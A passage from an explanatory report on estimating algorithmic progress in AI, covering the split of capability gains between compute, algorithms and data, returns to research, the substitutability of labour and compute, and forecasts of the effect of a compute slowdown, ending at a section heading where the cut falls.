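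Nobody observes q directly. It is the residual left after subtracting the part of the score attributed to compute. The economist Robert Solow measured technical progress the same way in 1957, when he subtracted the contributions of capital and labour from the growth of American output and attributed the rest to technical change. The Solow residual also includes any omitted input and any error in measuring the others. Likewise, q includes better architectures, better training data, training in reasoning, and any compute that the estimates miss, such as the compute used to generate artificial training text. It may also include tuning for benchmarks, although Ho and colleagues found only a small effect. Models scored about 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on others, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress and within the range of chance.

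In growth accounting, Solow could take the weight on capital from capital's share of national income by assuming competitive markets. The AI version has no comparable outside source for k, so analysts have to estimate it from AI models, which is difficult with the models available.

### Compute and time rise together

The obvious way to get a more precise slope is to use every model with a known training compute, rather than the twelve LLaMA models. Ho and colleagues tried this and obtained a k of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24. But models with more compute also tend to be newer, and newer models have better algorithms. A regression on compute alone therefore credits compute with part of the algorithmic improvement. In such a regression,

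estimated slope = true slope + (yearly gain in q) × (average years of later release per unit of ln C)

Both factors in the last term are positive, so the slope is too high. This makes the estimate of algorithmic progress too low, at 2.7-fold a year instead of 6-fold.

When the regression includes the release date, capability at fixed compute rises by 0.37 units a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls 20-fold a year, with a confidence interval of 7-fold to 40-fold. Those two estimates imply a k of about 0.12, only slightly more than half the slope without the date.

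The slope of 6.5 ECI points very likely has the same upward bias. At 29 ECI points per unit, the pooled slope of 0.22 converts to 6.5, the average slope within the LLaMA families to 4.9, and the slope from the regression with release dates to about 3.6. The conversion is rough, so the match with the pooled slope does not prove where the 6.5 came from, but a slope that controlled for release date should be lower.

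We can check what the 6.5 implies for the yearly gain. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as in the example of models X and Y, and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, the predicted gain is

6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) = 6.5 × (1.50 + 1.10) ≈ 17 points a year

against about 15 observed. The prediction is close, but it probably counts some progress twice. If the 6.5 already includes improvements that came with newer models, adding ln 3 for algorithms adds part of them again. The close match also says little about the split between compute and algorithms, for the same reason that the record could not separate models X and Y. The table starts from a gain of 15 points a year and compute growth of 4.5-fold, and calculates the efficiency growth that each slope would require.

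| Points per unit of ln C | Yearly gain from compute | Residual | Implied growth of algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.0 | 0 | none |
| 6.5 | 9.8 | 5.2 | 2.2-fold |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 4.5-fold |
| 4 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.4-fold |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 33-fold |

The first row shows model X, and the third shows model Y with its time trend interpreted as algorithmic progress. Reducing the slope from 5 to 3 lowers compute's contribution by only 3 points a year, but it raises estimated efficiency growth more than sevenfold.

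In real data, compute and release date aren't perfectly correlated, so a regression can partly separate their effects. Strong correlation between explanatory variables, called collinearity, makes the estimates less precise. If the correlation is r, each coefficient's standard error is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if the variables were uncorrelated, or about 3 times as large when r is 0.95 and 7 times when r is 0.99. When the estimated effect of compute is too high, the estimated effect of time is usually too low.

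A larger sample would narrow the standard errors but wouldn't remove another source of bias. The regression with release dates assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms on any given day. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the regression again attributes algorithmic gains to compute. Errors in measuring compute pull its slope towards zero and enlarge the residual. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes that its author's 2024 paper assumed developers had equally good algorithms. Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that actual growth might be as much as nine times slower.

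### Matching earlier models with less compute

Ho and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress without using a slope. They found the first model in a narrow band of capability, 0.3 units wide, then looked for later models in the band that had used less compute than any before them. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line through the models' compute and release dates to estimate the yearly reduction in compute. This method needs only the order of the models' capabilities and a band narrow enough to treat the models in it as equally capable.

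The median estimate over ten overlapping bands was about a 10-fold reduction in compute a year. Estimates for individual bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold. The band from 0.9 to 1.2 gave 3-fold, and the one just above it, from 1.2 to 1.5, gave 400-fold. With so few models in each band, one unusual release can determine the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. This difference arose because the two companies made different choices at about the same time, but treating it as a month of progress would imply a 244-million-fold reduction a year.

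A variant of the method held compute fixed and measured how much capability rose, giving a median of about 0.4 units a year, somewhat above the 0.3 from the equation. Ho and colleagues trusted these comparisons less than the estimate from the LLaMA families and used them mainly as a check. The comparisons avoid the bias in k, but the models that set new records for low compute are a selected group, and some may have needed little compute because they were distilled from a larger model whose training compute isn't counted.

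### Gains that depend on scale

Every estimate so far assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute for small and large models. Ho and colleagues said that this might be false and that they lacked the data to test it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested it by training models themselves, which let them vary the algorithm and the compute separately.

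Researchers tried to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, one at a time with older or simpler alternatives, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers did not test brought the total to about 76, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 2024 estimate.

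They then trained networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the savings grew with compute. Prediction error above its theoretical minimum usually falls as a power of training compute. Let the error be a₁ · C^(−s₁) for the old algorithm and a₂ · C^(−s₂) for the new one. When the new algorithm trains with compute C, the old one needs more by a factor of

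(a₁/a₂)^(1/s₁) · C^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

to reach the same error. If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If s₂ is larger, the saving grows with compute and has no single value. For example, if s₁ is 0.06 and s₂ is 0.09, it grows with the square root of compute, so the same invention is worth ten times as much to a developer with a hundred times the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with the level of accuracy required. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer at a modest level and 29 times as much at a higher one. Removing the Transformer's later improvements barely changed its scaling exponent, so those improvements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been following a 2020 formula that made their models too large for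 the amount of text they trained on. A calculation showed that the benefit of correcting this mistake also grows with compute.

Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, the pieces multiply as follows:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Depends on scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | no |
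| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. A 6.5-fold gap to the 22,000 figure remains, which could come from data, changes the experiments left out, or errors in the extrapolation. At 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the same calculation gives savings of only about 20-fold for the whole period, less than the 32-fold that ten years of Moore's law would give.

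Dividing capability gains between compute and algorithms is complicated because the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the reference algorithm. Suppose a company invents nothing for five years and only trains larger versions of its existing Transformer. Its efficiency would appear to rise every year relative to LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, but it wouldn't rise relative to an older Transformer of the same design. Gundlach and colleagues made this calculation for mixture-of-experts Transformers, which activate only part of the network at a time. Efficiency grew by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but didn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, over which the advantage was a constant factor of two. The part of the measured rate that comes from scaling would disappear under a cap on training compute.

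In the equation S = k · ln C + q, an innovation of this kind increases k rather than q. An analyst who holds k constant will attribute its effect to the residual and date it to the years when compute grew, not the year of the invention. The equation is useful for predicting the effect of a policy because q and C are assumed to vary separately, and such an innovation undermines that assumption.

The evidence for such a large effect is an extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so extending them to the 2023 frontier means multiplying compute by more than 100,000. Over that range, a small error in either exponent greatly changes the result, although the two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gains when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent. Researchers have also spent years tuning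 Transformers at large scale but very little time tuning LSTMs at that scale, so better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. The experiments provide good evidence that savings can depend on scale, but the 352-fold figure is much less certain.

### How much of the progress is data

The residual includes gains from better training text as well as better algorithms. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that forecasters should separate the two, because much of what they call algorithmic progress comes from data. Beren acknowledges that he is drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible, partly because the architectures of GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to explain a million-fold gain in efficiency, which is what 10-fold progress a year would mean over the six years between them. Developers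 have also moved from barely edited web pages to heavily filtered and partly synthetic text, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, measured the contributions of training recipes and training text separately. The researchers collected a representative public recipe and a representative public text collection for the years from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The combinations included old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text, so the two did not have to improve together as they had historically.

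Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 pair gave an improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold product of the separate factors. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, too, the combined gain was smaller than the gains measured one at a time implied.

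These models were tiny, and data quality may matter more for them than for frontier models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so training on poor text wastes much of its capacity. A large model can learn from both poor and good text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data. The researchers also stressed that better training recipes had made very large runs possible by preventing failures that never occur in small ones. A comparison of operations at a fixed small scale does not capture this benefit. The experiment supports Beren's claim for small models but does not show whether it holds for frontier models.

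The difference matters for forecasts because gains from better data filtering and gains from new architectures would have different limits. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, so better filtering can't keep yielding gains indefinitely. Steady growth in a single residual doesn't show which limit is closer.

### From 3-fold to 60-fold a year

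Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated about 1.6-fold with training data and model size held fixed. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated about 3-fold for pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025.

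| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1.57-fold | public recipes and text collections on small models, 2019–2025 |
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | fixed data and model size |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | architecture and training methods relative to LSTMs, 2012–2023, extrapolated to frontier compute |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3-fold | initial training of language models, 2012–2023 |
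| Ho and colleagues, slope within families | 6-fold | frontier models, mostly initial training |
| Ho and colleagues, matched capability | 10-fold (median) | later models that used less compute |
| Ho and colleagues, regression with release date | 20-fold | all models with compute estimates |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | catching up with an earlier capability, 2023–2025, including later stages of training |

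Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. Gundlach's 1.6-fold estimate excludes data, while the estimates based on benchmark scores include it. MIRI also counted post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason after its initial training on text, but *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* did not. The years covered also matter, because post-training became much more important with the reasoning models of late 2024.

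MIRI measured how the compute needed to catch up to a given capability falls over time by drawing a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The first developer to reach a capability often uses far more compute than necessary, and followers can learn from its methods or train on its outputs. Epoch AI recounts that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the abilities of its larger predecessor, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. This more than 30-fold reduction was possible only because BERT already existed. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability without allowing a developer to train a more capable frontier model with the same amount of compute.

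The rate at which compute requirements fall also depends on the level of capability being matched. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The rate for matching a recent frontier model can be quite different, particularly if the savings from an innovation grow with compute.

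Agreement between estimates can mislead for the same reason. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that imply efficiency doubles every six to eight months: one from Epoch AI, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an analysis of open-model prices after allowing for cheaper hardware. The Epoch AI estimate concerns the compute needed for training, while the price analysis concerns the price of running a finished model, so their agreement only weakly confirms either.

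Epoch AI's newsletter gives a guess of about 10-fold a year for efficiency growth across all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and describes the evidence as poor. The catch-up figures at the top of MIRI's range are almost certainly too high for forecasting the frontier. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year and compute 4.5-fold, a slope of 6.5 would imply a gain of 36 ECI points a year, more than twice the observed gain. Lowering the prediction to 15 points would require a slope of 2.7, below even the converted LLaMA 3.1 slope of about 3.5.

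## Estimating how researchers and compute produce better algorithms

To replace a fixed yearly rate of algorithmic progress with the equation for ideas, a modeller needs values for λ, which is the effect of extra research effort, and β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. The modeller must also decide what counts as research effort.

### What steady growth identifies

Let g_A and g_R be the yearly growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort in natural logarithms, so that 3-fold growth is ln 3, or 1.10. With a constant θ, the equation for ideas is

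g_A = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

Under balanced growth, A and R each grow at a constant rate. The left side then stays the same from year to year, so the right side must too. R^λ grows at the rate λ · g_R and A^(−β) shrinks at the rate β · g_A, and these cancel only if

λ · g_R = β · g_A, or g_A / g_R = λ / β

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. Efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so a record of steady growth identifies r but not λ or β separately.

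Suppose that efficiency and research effort have both grown 3-fold a year, which makes r equal to 1. One forecaster sets λ and β to 1, and another sets both to 0.25. They agree about the whole of the past and disagree about what happens next if research effort leaves its path:

| | λ = β = 1 | λ = β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of efficiency | 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
| Research effort doubles once, then grows as before: lead over the old path after one year | 67% | 19% |
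| The same lead in the long run | 100% | 100% |
| Research effort stops growing: total gain in efficiency over five years | 6.5-fold | 32-fold |

The ratio r is enough to forecast progress if research effort keeps growing at the same rate. It also gives the long-run rate of progress if research effort moves to a new steady growth rate, and the eventual gain from a one-off doubling of effort, a factor of 2^r. If AI systems did all the research and their effective number rose in proportion to A, we could replace R with A in the equation. The growth rate would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress would speed up if r were above 1 and slow down if it were below. But forecasting how far progress will get by a given date after a change in research effort also requires λ or β.

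### Returns to research in software and the wider economy

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) surveyed ways to estimate these parameters and tried them on six datasets. The simplest method is to divide the growth of output by the growth of research effort, which requires only two averages. With more data, a researcher can use regression, or add random shocks to the equation and find the parameter values that make the observed history most probable (maximum likelihood). For fields where the data provided little more than one average growth rate, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it using the available data.

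| Field | Measure of research effort | r from dividing growth rates | Fitted r | Uncertainty of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity, 1948–2014 | researchers | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06, assuming λ is positive |
| Stockfish chess engine | tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | authors of papers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 90% range 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | authors of papers | 1.5 | 1.4 | 90% range 0.8 to 2.4 |
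| Reinforcement learning | authors of papers | 1.7 | 1.6 | 90% range 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logic problems | authors of papers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 90% range 1.3 to 6.9 |

In the American data, productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 67 yearly observations are only about as informative as three for separating λ from β. The estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. A statistical test could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that researchers had no effect on productivity, so any case for an effect has to rest on other evidence.

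Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is a better case because its volunteers' testing did not grow steadily. Erdil and colleagues measured efficiency from the program's playing strength, counting about 100 rating points as a doubling, and research effort from the number of tests run on the project's shared computers. From 255 data points, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, with standard errors below 0.1. They also fitted the model to the first 80 percent of the data and found that the rest was about 16 times as likely under it as under a model without research effort, which is only modest support.

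Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year, while its testing grew 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return to research of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted r of 0.83. With the fitted r, efficiency would eventually grow only about 19 percent a year, so the program was still in an early, faster phase. Someone who assumes balanced growth would mistake that phase for a high return to research.

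Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress for each of the other four fields. In computer vision, this narrowed r from an initial range of 0.03 to 37 to between 0.8 and 2.4, but left wide ranges for β (0.2 to 4) and λ (0.3 to 6). Part of the precision in r came from their starting assumptions, which already made steady growth in both series the typical outcome.

### Measurement error and research that follows success

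All of these estimates depend on a measure of research effort. Erdil and colleagues described the problems of choosing one but did not claim to solve them. The number of chess programmers starts from a smaller base than the number of people working on all game-playing software, so it grows much faster and gives a lower r. A measure that fluctuates for unrelated reasons, such as a patent count after a change in patent law, makes research look ineffective and pulls the estimate of λ towards zero.

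AI has the same problem. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. That research is left out if we count only papers on language. Counting only the staff and chips at AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return.

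Errors in measuring A matter just as much. Published estimates of efficiency growth include 3-fold and 20-fold a year, and using the higher one would make r 2.7 times as high for the same research effort. If an innovation saves more compute at larger scale, A also depends on scale, so the equation can't use a single value for it.

Research effort may also respond to past success. More people join a field when it looks promising, so a correlation between effort and progress reflects influence in both directions, a problem economists call endogeneity. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that changes research effort and affects the rate of progress only through that effort. For chess, that might be an accident that gave volunteers more computers to test with. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none they trusted, so they left their estimates uncorrected. They could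 not say whether the bias made research look more or less effective than it is.

### Combining labour and compute

Research effort in AI includes both people and experimental compute, so a modeller also has to decide how to combine them. Ho and Whitfill weighted each by its share of research spending. This is justified if a company minimises its costs, because the last dollar spent on either input then adds the same amount of research, and each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. They put compute's share at two thirds. At OpenAI after late 2022, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, so research effort grew about 3.2-fold, slightly faster than the 3-fold growth they assumed for algorithmic efficiency.

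These weights describe small changes near the mix of labour and compute that companies have used, so they don't show what would happen if AI systems supplied a hundred times as much labour while the number of chips stayed the same. That depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the S-shaped function in the benchmark equations). If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent.

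Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a production function in which σ is constant:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how much F rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming equal weights and starting values of 1.

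| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that only more compute can raise. Whitfill and Wu showed that in the second case AI researchers could not produce explosive progress with a fixed stock of chips unless β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They thought a negative β unlikely, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause explosive progress.

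### What prices can reveal

Before their paper, nobody had a direct estimate of σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate and pointing to manufacturing plants for comparison. Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what AI companies buy. At the lowest cost, the ratio of what an extra unit of compute and an extra worker add to research equals the ratio of their prices:

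(γ / (1 − γ)) · (L/K)^(1/σ) = p / w

where p is the price of compute and w is the wage. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

so σ is the slope of compute per employee against the relative price of labour. Neither A, λ nor β appears in the equation, which means that the researchers could estimate σ without measuring algorithmic progress at all. In exchange, they had to assume that companies choose their inputs at the lowest cost.

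The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although the years listed add up to 25. Headcounts came from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018, with gaps filled from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records. The price of compute is the rental cost of the chips each company probably had at the time.

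Experimental compute was the least reliably measured input. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on experimental compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would not by itself bias the slope, because the constant term absorbs any fixed ratio, but a ratio that changed over time would.

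The regression gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the data.

### Operations or frontier experiments

A billion operations may buy less useful research than they used to. If a method has to prove itself at close to the size of the newest models, a laboratory needs ever more compute to test the same number of ideas. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a version in which researchers combine their labour with near-frontier experiments. The number of experiments is

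E = x · K / C

where C is training compute and x allows for smaller tests. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier's size are informative, x is 1,000. With E in place of K in the production function, the equation to estimate becomes

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln C + constant

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when data uncertainty is included. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. If σ is about zero, labour and frontier experiments are close to perfect complements, and extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

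The same purchases can support opposite conclusions. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to wages while a company's experimental and training compute both grow 100-fold and its staff grows 2.8-fold. Compute per employee rises 36-fold in response to a 4-fold change in price, so σ is ln 36 / ln 4, or about 2.6. But a frontier experiment now takes 100 times as many operations, so it costs 25 times as much relative to wages. The company runs the same number of experiments with 2.8 times the staff, so experiments per employee fall 2.8-fold. Measured in experiments instead of raw compute, σ is ln 2.8 / ln 25, or about 0.3.

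Whitfill and Wu gave one reason to doubt the version that counts operations. If it were right, controlling for training compute should not change the estimated σ, but the estimate fell sharply when they did so. However, they measured experimental compute as a third of training compute, so the control variable is also part of the quantity that the regression explains. Controlling for it would pull the estimate towards zero even if that version were right.

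In the version that counts experiments, the number of frontier experiments never changes, because experimental compute is always a third of training compute in the data. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote. If σ were zero, companies would need a fixed number of staff per experiment, so their headcounts would have stayed constant. But staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to three-fold a year between 2022 and 2024. Either the number of experiments grew or σ is above zero, and in both cases the estimate of −0.10 is unreliable.

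### Four companies and one trend

Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions with different samples and measures:

| Data or method | σ, counting operations | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
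| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They described the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That holds for the right-hand column, but changing how they calculated the price of compute moved the other estimate from strong substitutes to weak complements. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of about 0.65, so it doesn't exclude a value below 1 either.

The agreement between most of the rows is also weaker evidence than it seems. All four companies faced falling chip prices and rising training budgets over the same years. The regressions remove permanent differences between companies but not changes that affected them all, so anything else that increased compute per employee over the decade, such as easier access to investors' money, can look like a response to prices. The estimate from DeepMind alone is almost the same as the full-sample estimate because DeepMind's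 records contain the same trend. The standard errors allow for correlated errors within each company, but such estimates tend to be too small with only four companies.

Companies also choose wages and compute together. If researchers become better at using large amounts of compute, laboratories will bid up their pay and buy more chips for each of them. Compute per employee will then rise with wages in the regression even if neither input can replace the other. To correct for this, Whitfill and Wu used the general level of skilled wages near each company as an instrument, and the estimates hardly changed. But the instrument works only if local wages affect a laboratory's mix of inputs solely through the cost of labour. This may not hold in a city where AI companies are large employers, because an AI boom could raise both local wages and spending on chips. The estimates would also be wrong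 if companies could not get all the chips they wanted at the listed price, because their purchases would then reflect the shortage as well as the price.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, the assumption on which the two versions differ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. A better dataset of the same kind could correct the constant ratio of one third, but it would still cover only a few companies during one long boom.

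### Randomising inside a laboratory

Randomly assigning inputs could remove their correlation with trends. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that laboratories randomise both the labour and the experimental compute that teams receive. They said this would be expensive and offered two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

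Those three comparisons would be enough to estimate most of the model. Doubling both inputs doubles F, so the speed of progress rises by a factor of 2^λ, which gives λ. The separate effects of more researchers and more compute then give γ and σ. β would remain unknown, because a short experiment takes place at one level of algorithmic efficiency and can't measure how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises.

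Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to distinguish between values of σ, however. With equal weights and λ equal to 1, it would speed up progress by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if σ is 1 and by 47 percent if σ is 2.58. Managers are unlikely to guess the speedup precisely enough to tell these cases apart, and an experiment would need many teams to do so. A tenfold increase in labour would separate them far better, with progress at 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 times the original speed, but AI labour may be the only affordable way to provide it. Teams also use one another's discoveries, so enlarging one team may have a different effect from enlarging a whole laboratory. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether improvements carry over to frontier scale requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

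No laboratory appears to have published such an experiment by late 2026, and in September Cunningham and colleagues still listed it among the data they wanted. The nearest result comes from METR (2026), which studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure comes from contest records without random assignment, and a single marginal cost cannot identify λ, β or σ. Modellers therefore still have to assume a value for σ or leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it out of an otherwise detailed model of automated research.

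## Forecasting what a compute slowdown would do

Some forecasts don't need separate values for λ and β. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a two-equation model to predict how METR's time horizon would respond if developers' computing power grew more slowly. The forecast depends on a single ratio, which the paper estimates from past growth rates.

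### From two equations to one ratio

One equation makes the time horizon h a function of effective compute:

h = f(A · C)

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and f can be any smooth function. The other is the equation for ideas, with experimental compute K as the only research input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · K^λ

Here λ and β are both above zero. Let g with a subscript be a yearly growth rate in natural logarithms, and let ε be the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of C and A, so

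g_h = ε · (g_C + g_A)

Under balanced growth, efficiency grows r = λ/β times as fast as research effort, as the previous section showed. Research effort here is just K, which gives

g_h = ε · (g_C + r · g_K)

Now suppose that a developer always divides its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both parts then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and

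g_h = ε · (1 + r) · g

The last step uses the historical record from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon and R&D compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. Since r is also constant, ε must have been constant too, even though effective compute rose by several orders of magnitude. Only a power law has a constant elasticity, so h must be proportional to (A · C)^ε. If this power law continues to hold, the growth rate of the horizon will remain ε(1 + r) times the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

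This is an example of Marschak's point that a policy question may need only a combination of parameters. To get the multiple, Whitfill and colleagues divided past horizon growth by past compute growth, both on a logarithmic scale, at OpenAI, the company with the most data on both. They estimated its R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, excluding compute used to serve customers. To convert dollars into operations, they had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what the chips cost and how fully OpenAI used them. The horizon doubled every 7 months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year, and R&D compute grew almost as fast, so the multiple is about 1.

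### What the ratio assumes

We can't test the two equations themselves with data from a period of steady growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume that all algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, which means b is zero in the notation of models X and Y. If algorithmic efficiency instead grew 3.5-fold a year regardless of experiments, the historical data would look the same, but halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by only about a quarter.

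The model also assumes research labour never limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out self-sustaining acceleration through software alone, so their forecasts apply only until any such acceleration begins. To see how much the assumption matters for human researchers, they added labour L to the equation for ideas, replacing K with K^(1−α) · L^α. If hiring slows along with compute, the original result still holds. If the number of staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

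That calculation gave labour a weight of 0.67, although Ho and Whitfill, the source of the estimate, gave about that weight to compute. They also used a higher figure for staff growth at OpenAI, 2.3-fold a year. Trying both weights and both growth rates gives reductions of 37 to 46 percent, so the conclusion changes little for human staff. The extension doesn't cover AI systems that multiply research labour many times over. In that case the elasticity of substitution matters a great deal, and the formula assumes it equals 1.

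The fixed split between training and experiments matters more. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, laboratories could keep training compute growing 5-fold a year for another year or two after growth in their total compute slows, by giving training a larger share. Whitfill and colleagues argued that assuming a fixed split causes little error if training and experimental compute grow at similar rates, or if experiments' share of compute is about r times training's share. But elsewhere they assumed that training takes a tenth of R&D compute, which makes experiments' share nine times training's. Their value for r is 0.95, so the second condition fails.

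With those values, if the growth rate of total R&D compute halves but training compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, horizon growth at first falls by 27 percent rather than by half. Training would take all of a laboratory's R&D compute within four years, so the laboratory could not continue this beyond then.

The proportional result also leaves out the time algorithmic progress takes to slow down. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the half-life of this adjustment is only months, because compute is growing so fast. But the half-life depends on λ, which can't be identified from data on steady growth. When the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the growth rate of efficiency gets halfway to its new level in about 8 months if λ is 1 and 33 months if λ is 0.25. With a low λ, the early milestones would be delayed less than the model predicts.

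### A test on two model families

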